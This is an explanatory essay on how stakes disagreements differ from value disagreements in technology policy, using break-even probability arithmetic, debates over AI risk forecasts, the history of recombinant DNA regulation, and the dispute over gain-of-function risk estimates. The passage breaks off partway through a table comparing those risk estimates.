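# Governing a technology when parties disagree by orders of magnitude about its stakes

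## How the same values can lead to opposite policies

Governments, companies and scientific bodies often have to set rules for a technology before anyone knows how much it will matter. The parties' estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of a hundred or even a million, so people who want much the same things end up on opposite sides. In the 1970s, biologists disagreed about whether gene splicing could start an epidemic, and chemists and manufacturers disagreed about whether the gases in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Today experts disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will add a little to economic growth or put human survival at risk.

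A *stakes estimate* is a party's judgement of how likely a technology is to have a very large effect and how large that effect would be. Two parties have a *stakes disagreement* if their dispute would largely disappear once they shared an estimate. They have a *value disagreement* if they would still disagree after agreeing on every probability and consequence. The high-estimate party thinks the stakes are very large, and the low-estimate party thinks they are ordinary.

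Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* sets two very different forecasts from 2023 side by side. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would raise annual US growth by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Even if a voter who believes Christiano and one who believes Cowen care equally about safety and prosperity, each will find the other's policies bewildering.

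### A test for telling them apart

One way to tell whether two parties disagree about the stakes or about something else is to ask each what policy it would want if the other's estimate were right. If the party with the low estimate would want strict rules, and the party with the high estimate would drop them, they disagree about the stakes. If either party would keep its position, that position depends on something other than its estimate.

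In 2025 two groups of AI forecasters came close to running this test on themselves in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change of the kind that electricity brought. In the joint essay, the "normal technology" group agreed that the world would not be normal at all if AI able to do virtually everything that top humans do came into use within ten years. The *AI 2027* group agreed that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist. Both groups also backed independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They ran only part of the test, because each side mostly granted what the world would look like on the other's premise and said less about which laws it would then want. Still, the essay is consistent with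 AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which the *AI 2027* group says the two sides disagree because it expects AI to advance much faster.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same pattern on a larger scale. They used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimists with pessimists. For each pair, they used the models to identify contradictions and check which would disappear if the pair resolved another one. They counted the rest as root disagreements. On the risk of human extinction and comparable catastrophes, about 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts and 11% were about value judgements. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree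 about how gradually AI will improve and whether anyone could recover from its failures.

Companion chatbots produced a different kind of dispute. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not contest her measurements, but objected that real human contact is preferable. Her data would not answer his objection, so this is a disagreement about values. The 11% figure for extinction risk is rough because the guests of one podcast don't represent the public, and the models had to infer the more than 40% of value premises that speakers left unstated. The figure also gives every contradiction equal weight, although a whole dispute can depend on a single value judgement.

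### The break-even probability

A short calculation shows how estimates alone can split two parties. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, and a party puts the probability of that loss at p. Without the precaution, the party expects to lose pL. With it, the party pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth its cost when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

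which simplifies to prL > C. The left-hand side, prL, is the expected benefit. Dividing both sides by rL gives the *break-even probability*:

p* = C/(rL).

A party whose p lies above p* should want the precaution, and a party whose p lies below it should not.

Suppose a precaution costs $100 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, which is roughly a year of world output. Then rL is $10 trillion and p* is 1%. The two parties' probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and whose concerned experts put it at 20%. The table shows what each party would expect to gain from the precaution if it valued the loss at $100 trillion, three times as much, or a third as much.

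| Value placed on the loss | Expected benefit at 0.12% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $12 billion | $2 trillion |
| Three times as much | $36 billion | $6 trillion |
| A third as much | $4 billion | $667 billion |
| Verdict at a cost of $100 billion | Refuse | Insist |

If the parties swapped probability estimates, they would also swap policies, but a threefold difference in how they value the loss would not change either party's policy. Their probabilities differ by a factor of about 167, or more than two orders of magnitude. The low-estimate party would change its policy only if it valued the loss above about $833 trillion, and the high-estimate party only if it valued the loss below $5 trillion.

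People can also disagree about r, the share of the risk that the measure would remove. A party that put the risk at 20% but thought the measure would remove only 0.1% of it would expect a benefit of $20 billion and refuse to pay. Opposition to a particular safety rule is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks the risk is low, since they may think the rule would not work.

### Where values and interests enter the estimates

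The separation is less clean than the arithmetic suggests, because L is partly a moral choice. It depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a later harm counts, and on the weight given to people not yet born. If 10 billion people lived in each century for the next billion years, there would be 10^17 future people, over ten million times the 8 billion or so alive now. A party that counted all of them fully would count extinction as so great a loss that it would want the precaution even at 0.12%. Two parties with identical forecasts could therefore disagree completely because of their values alone. The test still works if the parties swap only their physical forecasts (how many deaths, how much lost output, when) and each keeps its own view of how bad those outcomes are.

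The burden of proof is another value choice that can be mistaken for a factual one. When nobody can measure p, a regulator who waits for proof of harm acts as though p were below p*, while one who demands proof of safety acts as though it were above. The two may agree on the science but differ in which mistake they would rather make.

A single number for p can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance and much less from randomness. If p* falls between the lower and upper bounds on p, the break-even formula does not settle the matter, and the parties have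 to decide how to treat what they do not know.

Interests also distort beliefs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked precaution against genetically modified crops, on which their American competitors relied far more heavily. Second Thoughts suggests that many people may judge whether an AI disaster could come without warning by whether they want regulation. If asked to adopt the other side's estimate, such people may give a new excuse instead of an honest answer. Even sincere people find the exercise difficult. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

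Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* goes further and argues that most AI debates are not really about evidence. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so people rely on philosophy, political intuition or tribal loyalty, and one temperament tends to produce similar answers to separate questions. This plausibly explains where estimates come from. The distinction between stakes and values still matters, because a person whose temperament led them to an estimate of 20% would want different laws if their estimate were 0.12%. But if the explanation is right, new evidence is less likely to bring the estimates together.

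### Tiny probabilities of vast loss

As L grows without bound, p* shrinks towards zero. Any probability above zero then justifies any finite cost, provided the imagined loss is large enough. Philosophers call this view *fanaticism*, and it follows from maximising expected value when there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* uses an example to show why many people recoil from maximizing expected value. Someone with a year of happy life left accepts a trade that gives them ten years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive because it offers ten times the reward for slightly more risk. After some 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of less than one in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die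 at once. Stopping after ten trades would have given them a more than 99% chance of ten billion years.

Decision theorists also raise a more technical objection. A gamble can have infinite expected value even though every prize is finite, if the prizes grow fast enough as they become less likely. A fanatical gambler prefers such a gamble to any prize it can pay, so they would trade whatever they won, plus a fee, for another ticket. They end up worse off than if they had kept both the prize and the fee.

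One way to avoid fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of vast outcomes dominate a decision, is to cap how much any outcome can count, so that ever larger losses add less and less. Another, which D'Alembert and Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) shows that capped theories, if they also measure the value of the world by adding up individual lives, can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. With a threshold, dividing one risk into enough small ones can cause all of it to be ignored. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let present choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and that fanaticism is easier to believe. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett) replies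 that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger with reflection.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position between these two views. He holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of both. He adds that in real circumstances any reasonable theory must very often rank options by expected value, though some freedom remains in sufficiently extreme cases.

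Taking a probability of 0.12% seriously does not require fanaticism. It is about one in 830, and people routinely buy insurance against chances of that sort. In most policy disputes, the trouble starts when an advocate defends a measure by raising L after each objection to p, so it helps to fix L at a stated figure before arguing about the rest. Distrust of tiny probabilities is also no reason to reject a measure that lowers a risk from 20% to 19.9%, because the danger is still likely enough to take seriously even though the reduction is small.

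### False alarms, missed dangers and waiting

A precaution against a danger that proves unreal is a false alarm and wastes C. Failing to take one against a real danger forfeits protection worth rL. In the example, a missed danger costs $10 trillion and a false alarm $100 billion, a ratio of a hundred to one. A government facing a hundred separate risks, each with a probability of exactly 1%, would therefore break even on average by paying for all hundred precautions, although about ninety-nine would prove unnecessary. The low-estimate party could then point to a long list of false alarms, even though the policy had been sound. High-estimate parties can point to missed dangers. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to real risks, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide.

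A government can often wait and learn before it acts. The case for waiting depends on irreversibility, meaning how much of the harm would be impossible to undo by the time the evidence came in. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real, and a share s of the risk falls within that year. A party that puts the probability of danger at 2%, twice the break-even probability, expects a net gain of $100 billion from acting now. If s is 5%, waiting is worth about $188 billion, because the party will probably learn that it doesn't need to spend the money. If s is 50%, waiting is worth $98 billion, so acting now is slightly better. A party at 20% should act now if s exceeds about 4%, while a party at 0.12% should wait whatever s is.

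So a dispute over whether to wait for evidence can be a disagreement about stakes, this time about s. Second Thoughts quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying he had never heard a persuasive argument that regulators would act too late if they waited for empirical evidence of AI's dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander, defending a proposed AI safety bill, answered a related objection by comparing it to opposing nuclear safety rules because no plant had yet melted down. Ball's position makes sense if warning signs will come well before a catastrophe, and Alexander's if they may not.

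Precautions can be irreversible as well. Cosmos Institute reports that critics of early AI regulation fear that rules, once agreed, are hard to undo. The example above assumes that the $100 billion cannot be recovered. If the government could cancel the measure and recover most of the money, acting early would look better even to parties with fairly low estimates.

### The precautionary principle

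The *precautionary principle* is the best-known attempt to turn these concerns into a rule. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in at least fourteen international documents, in widely differing versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, issued at a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

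Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all" because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a new drug may prevent side effects but also deny patients a cure, so a regulator who must avoid every possible harm can neither allow the drug nor forbid it. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses from a new technology more keenly than the gains they forgo without it, and they neglect the unintended effects of regulation. He wants governments to weigh costs against benefits instead.

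The Rio version largely withstands this criticism because it requires measures to be cost-effective, and a government can count a precaution's own dangers when judging this. Adding those dangers to the break-even formula as an expected harm H gives p* = (C + H)/(rL). If the $100 billion precaution also delayed medical advances worth $400 billion, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 5%, and a party that put the probability at 20% would still insist on the precaution.

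Sunstein later allowed for some precaution. A critical review of his book *Laws of Fear* in the magazine *America* describes his "anti-catastrophe principle", which would limit regulatory precaution to potentially catastrophic hazards. The reviewer, who favored protecting people from pollutants before science has fully explained the harm, placed him on industry's side of the debate. The principle is also hard to apply to technologies with disputed stakes, because someone must first decide which hazards are potentially catastrophic, and the high-estimate and low-estimate parties disagree about that.

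## Recombinant DNA: rules that were loosened as risks were tested

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists had to decide which of their experiments might be catastrophic before anyone had measured the danger. They had just learned to make *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different sources, often different species. In a typical experiment, a researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome) with an enzyme, splices in a fragment from another organism and puts the loop into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign fragment along with its own genes. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species whose ordinary strains live in the human gut.

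### A pause before any accident

The first alarm over recombinant DNA was about an experiment nobody had yet done. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would also multiply in *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she had already isolated a suitable plasmid and shown that she could put it back into bacteria. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall that he feared putting a tumour virus into a gut bacterium might cause cancer in people. Berg postponed that part of the work.

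Some evidence already suggested that SV40 was less dangerous than it looked. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that experts who met in 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million recipients. Fredrickson later issued the rules for recombinant DNA research as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

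In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Colleagues who heard about it at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They feared that gut bacteria would pass such DNA on and spread cancer or other diseases. They admitted that the risk had not been demonstrated and that waiting would delay worthwhile research.

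This was a voluntary *moratorium*, a temporary halt to a kind of work while people write rules or gather evidence. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes compliance as universal.

Hardly anyone put a number on the danger, yet the positions were very far apart. Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical measurements had helped others work out the structure of DNA, warned in a 1976 letter to *Science* that "you cannot recall a new form of life". Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared that moving genes between bacteria and higher organisms would breach a long-standing evolutionary barrier. Both argued that the harm could be irreversible, because an escaped microbe can multiply, whereas a chemical leak dilutes. It might be too late to act by the time evidence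 of harm arrived.

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter, but both came to think the danger imaginary. Cohen argued that bacteria and higher organisms had been exchanging genes all along, and in 1977 he and Shing Chang showed that living *E. coli* cells could cut and join foreign DNA by themselves. Talbot's history of the NIH rules, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, also points out that the inserted DNA usually came to less than a thousandth of what the cell already had, so a bacterium given frog DNA was still almost entirely a bacterium.

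Watson's change of mind suggests that much of the dispute was about the stakes. He supported a halt while he thought the danger might be real and opposed one when he no longer did. Sinsheimer also had objections that no measurement of risk would have answered.

### Agreement at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg and the other organisers wanted them to decide whether to end the moratorium, and on what terms. A panel on plasmids presented a long scheme for classifying experiments. A panel on animal viruses thought existing rules for tumour viruses would mostly be enough, but one member, Andrew Lewis, wanted certain work to wait for safer carriers. When Watson called for ending the moratorium without the plasmid panel's restrictions, Maxine Singer, one of the organisers,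 asked him what had changed in six months.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, did the most to break the deadlock at the meeting by championing *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude (*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975). It also answered Chargaff's point fairly directly, since a microbe that dies when it escapes doesn't need to be recalled. Containment made the size of the disagreement matter less, too. A biologist who thought an experiment was a thousand times more dangerous than a colleague did could still accept it if a weakened host cut the risk by a factor of a hundred million.

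On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson thinks the panel made the scientists more determined to reach agreement. If so, they agreed both because their arguments had converged and because they wanted to keep control of their own work.

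The next morning Berg put a provisional statement to a show of hands. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. In the published version, Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the participants might assess the risks differently. But the participants had agreed that containment should match the estimated risk, start strict, and change as knowledge improved. The published version also listed experiments too dangerous to do with the facilities of the day. A new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

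### The containment grid

NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They combined two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each scale was meant to guard against failures in the other.

The physical scale had four levels:

- **P1** was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, where people worked on open benches and followed standard hygiene.
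- **P2** added limits on entry, a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for any procedure that threw up a lot of fine droplets.
- **P3** required a separate laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed inwards, and moved all work with open vessels into cabinets.
- **P4** was an isolated facility with airlocks and compulsory showers, where researchers handled organisms through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets.

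Time's *Doomsday* describes one of the first P4 laboratories as a gleaming white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence at NIH.

The biological scale, EK, applied to K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that scientists had taken from a patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. K-12 no longer settled easily in the human gut. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with plasmids or viruses that rarely spread to other bacteria. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacteria, or the plasmid or virus carrying the inserted DNA, until that DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions in no more than one in 100 million cells. If a worker swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the chance that any of them preserved the foreign DNA would be about one in 100,000. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had passed further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

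The table shows where the guidelines placed some common experiments. Unless otherwise noted, the researcher inserted a mixture of fragments from all of the source's DNA.

| | EK1 | EK2 | EK3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | – | – |
| **P2** | Plants | Cold-blooded vertebrates; purified bird genes | – |
| **P3** | Purified bird genes | Birds | Primates; animal viruses |
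| **P4** | – | Primates; animal viruses | – |

Suppose a researcher wanted to put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents, into K-12. The researcher first had to check the list of experiments not yet allowed, which included work with dangerous pathogens, genes for powerful toxins, and any release into the environment. Polyoma was not on the list, because the ban on tumour viruses began at moderate risk and the National Cancer Institute rated polyoma low-risk. The required containment then depended on the source of the DNA, and animal viruses needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. In January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the researcher needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories. After isolating a single type of recombinant and showing that it lacked the harmful viral genes, the researcher could move down to P3 with EK2.

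The rules thus gave researchers a reason to test risks, since someone who purified a bird gene to 99% and showed that it was harmless could drop one step on either scale. But the starting levels were guesses. Primate DNA was treated as the most dangerous kind because it might carry viruses or genes that worked in people, though no one had tested whether this made bacteria harmful. The two barriers could also fail together. People taking antibiotics were more likely to harbour K-12, so under the guidelines they were supposed to stay away from the work until they finished the drugs.

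### Testing the fears

In June 1977, infectious disease specialists and molecular biologists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12. Talbot reports that they agreed it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Researchers had tried to make it dangerous by giving it genes from dysentery bacteria, and had failed. Some of the evidence predated the rules. Two British bacteriologists had told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thought the debate moved too fast for the audience to absorb such findings.

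Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, initially thought the risk was high. In 1974 he circulated a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions than Berg had proposed. He then led the work on the first approved EK2 strain, and by 1977 his own tests had persuaded him that recombinant K-12 posed no real danger. In October of that year, one of the scientists who had called for the pause also wrote that three years of experience had changed their assessment.

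The Falmouth consensus still rested mostly on what people knew about ordinary K-12. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH wanted to test the original fear directly by putting the complete DNA of a tumour virus into gut bacteria and exposing animals to them. They chose polyoma because it has no known link to human disease and infects mice so easily that mice should show signs of infection if the bacteria could deliver a working virus. They planned to feed the bacteria to some mice, inject them into others, and then test the animals' blood for polyoma antibodies.

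In May 1977 lawyers for an infant living in Frederick, Maryland, asked a federal court to block the experiment at nearby Fort Detrick, arguing that even a minute escape would threaten life. The experiment was delayed while NIH completed an environmental review. The judge then allowed it to proceed in *Mack v. Califano* (Smith, 1978). He relied on the P4 laboratory, an EK2 host that needed chemicals not found in nature, and polyoma's record in humans. He also noted that the court's role was only to ensure that officials had taken a "hard look" at the consequences.

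Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the results in 1979. Live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice when swallowed or injected. The DNA could still cause infection once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid, so the bacterium had acted as a barrier rather than the means of spread imagined in the 1974 letter. A less reassuring result came when the team put two copies end to end in a virus that attacks bacteria and injected the product into mice. Some became infected, although far less readily than with polyoma virus itself.

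Critics pointed to that exception. One wrote to Fredrickson in 1979 that the NIH results were far from clear-cut and left important questions from Falmouth unanswered. The historian Susan Wright later argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists had concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, the scenario they could most easily refute, and had given less attention to laboratory workers. The criticism is fair, since testing one virus in one weakened host can't show that every possible combination is safe. But the experiment was a hard test of the fear that had started the moratorium, and a clear infection from the live bacteria would have been strong grounds for keeping the rules.

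### How NIH loosened the rules

NIH published the first major revision in December 1978, eighteen months after Falmouth. It had mailed a draft to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The new version lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also brought in more outsiders. The advisory committee, which began with 14 scientists, now had 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each institution's own biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

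The most useful change was probably a standing procedure for amending the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before an open meeting, the committee voted, and an official announced the decision and the reasons for it. Talbot counts a revision roughly every three months from then on. In September 1979 the committee voted for a broad exemption for work with K-12, and by 1982 NIH had exempted many more experiments and dropped many requirements for advance approval. But when two prominent biologists proposed making the rules voluntary, the committee kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

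By 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms without a demonstrated hazard. Fredrickson warns against using that record to judge the people at Asilomar, who could not have known it. The precautions may have been worth taking even if the alarm was false. They delayed some experiments by several years and required money for special laboratories, but most of the delayed research could go ahead later.

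As gene splicing became routine, the committee turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by adding or altering genes. In July 1996, NIH proposed to abolish the committee, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The committee survived with a smaller role until April 2019, when an NIH amendment ended its case-by-case review of gene-therapy trials. Local biosafety committees continued to review laboratory work, while research that makes pathogens more dangerous came under separate rules.

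### Cambridge and Congress

The 1976 guidelines originally bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies were free to ignore them, and people who lived near a laboratory had no say in whether to accept its risks.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a physician and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month.

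Laypeople who had listened to both sides ended up close to the compromise the scientists had written. This is evidence against the belief, common among researchers at the time, that public involvement would lead to a ban. It doesn't prove that the compromise was right, since the board depended on experts for its facts. The board also gave the decision a legitimacy that the Asilomar vote lacked, because the people who would bear the risk had taken part. Several other places, including Princeton, Berkeley and New York State, made the NIH guidelines compulsory within their borders.

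Congress tried to do the same for the whole country. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. They disagreed over many provisions, including whether federal law should override stricter local laws. Meanwhile, the Falmouth findings were making the danger look smaller. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* observes that interest in regulation rose and fell with perceptions of risk, and in this case it fell before Congress had passed a law. In 1980 NIH instead let companies submit their work for review voluntarily, and many did. Industry compliance therefore depended largely on goodwill, and the system was never tested by a company with strong reasons to refuse.

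### What the agenda left out

Sheldon Krimsky, the professor of urban policy on the Cambridge board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the Asilomar organisers had turned a broad social question into a technical one about laboratory safety. Wright argued similarly but put more weight on commercial and military interests. The historian Charles Weiner described the focus as "on the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, 2025, a campaign site critical of genetic engineering). Some scientists had complained at the time. A group named Science for the People sent the conference an open letter asking for public participation before research resumed, but the participants never formally discussed it. Later that year, Sinsheimer objected that the meeting had not explicitly considered where the work might lead, including the genetic engineering of human beings (recounted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

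Berg later replied that the organisers had left these subjects out on purpose, because they had only three and a half days, the safety question was urgent, and uses such as altering human genes were still speculative. His defence has some merit. The participants barely managed to agree on plasmids and viruses, and a meeting that also had to settle the ethics of human engineering might well have agreed on nothing. Leaving out disputes about values limited the meeting to a dispute about stakes, which experiments could help to resolve.

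The defence is weaker for commerce and weapons, because neither was a remote concern. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, three months before the conference, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Containment rules help researchers avoid accidents, but they don't stop a state that wants a dangerous organism, and the finding that K-12 was harmless had no bearing on that risk.

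Fifty years later, in February 2025, a meeting at Asilomar discussed much of what the first had excluded. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports 300 participants from six continents. They included early-career researchers and Indigenous organisations. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the 2025 meeting's five themes with the single safety question of 1975. The themes included biological weapons, the use of AI in biology, synthetic cells and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

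The wider guest list did not satisfy everyone. During the meeting, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported a statement in which campaigners and academics challenged the conference's democratic legitimacy and said that scientists must not regulate themselves.

The participants produced 27 separate "entreaties" instead of trying to repeat the single agreement of 1975 or deliver a joint verdict on it. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* presents them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, each entreaty needed at least 30 participants to sign it. That is about a tenth of those present, so an entreaty could be released without the support of most participants. No funding agency was ready to turn the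 entreaties into rules the next day.

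## Gain-of-function research: risk estimates millions of times apart

The dispute over recombinant DNA eased partly because researchers could feed mice the bacteria they feared and see what happened. Nobody can run that test on people with a virus that might start a pandemic, and estimates of the risk from *gain-of-function research* have never converged. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the dispute is about a small part of that work, in which researchers make a dangerous pathogen deadlier or better at spreading.

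The dispute began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not pass easily between people. Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done similar work. Supporters argued that such experiments would help governments recognise a natural strain on its way to becoming a pandemic.

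In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. Tests on natural strains could generally continue. Biologists themselves had called the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but the government imposed this pause through its grants and could only ask scientists with existing or private funding to join. During the pause, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, was to recommend a lasting policy.

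### Two calculations

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, supported the pause, which affected perhaps 18 NIH projects. They asked for a quantitative risk assessment and offered a rough calculation as an example.

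One estimate of the risk started from accident reports by US laboratories handling the most tightly regulated pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-strictest of four levels. This was over 2,044 laboratory-years of work, so the infection rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus, the chance of uncontrolled spread ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory would start a pandemic in any given year.

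Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why this estimate might be too high, such as extra precautions in many of the laboratories concerned. They also listed reasons why it might be too low. For example, the 2,044 laboratory-years included BSL2 and BSL4 laboratories, but the four infections came only from BSL3 laboratories.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier replied that a national average was a poor guide to the risk at his own laboratory. He calculated the infection rate per person instead of per laboratory. About 10,000 people a year had access to the regulated pathogens, or 70,000 person-years over the seven-year period, and none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore put the rate of viral infection below one in 70,000 per person per year.

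He then made three reductions for his laboratory's precautions:

- He divided by 10 for airtight cabinets, protective clothing, experienced staff, and a rule that people handling animals work in pairs.
- He divided by almost 3 because the staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and flu vaccines prevent about 65% of infections in healthy adults.
- He divided by 5 because staff would take antiviral drugs straight after an accident, which prevents about 80% of infections.

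That reduced his estimate to less than one infection per ten million person-years, or less than one per million years with ten people using the laboratory.

Fouchier started from the same 5% to 60% chance of spread. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by another 100 because a quarantined worker would have at most one contact, compared with about 100 in five days for an ordinary adult. He divided by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among humans. Multiplying everything together, he concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less than once in 33 billion years. He called the risk "negligible", since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

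Per laboratory-year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is 30 to 40 million times higher than Fouchier's. The table shows where the gap comes from.

| Change made by Fouchier | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 |
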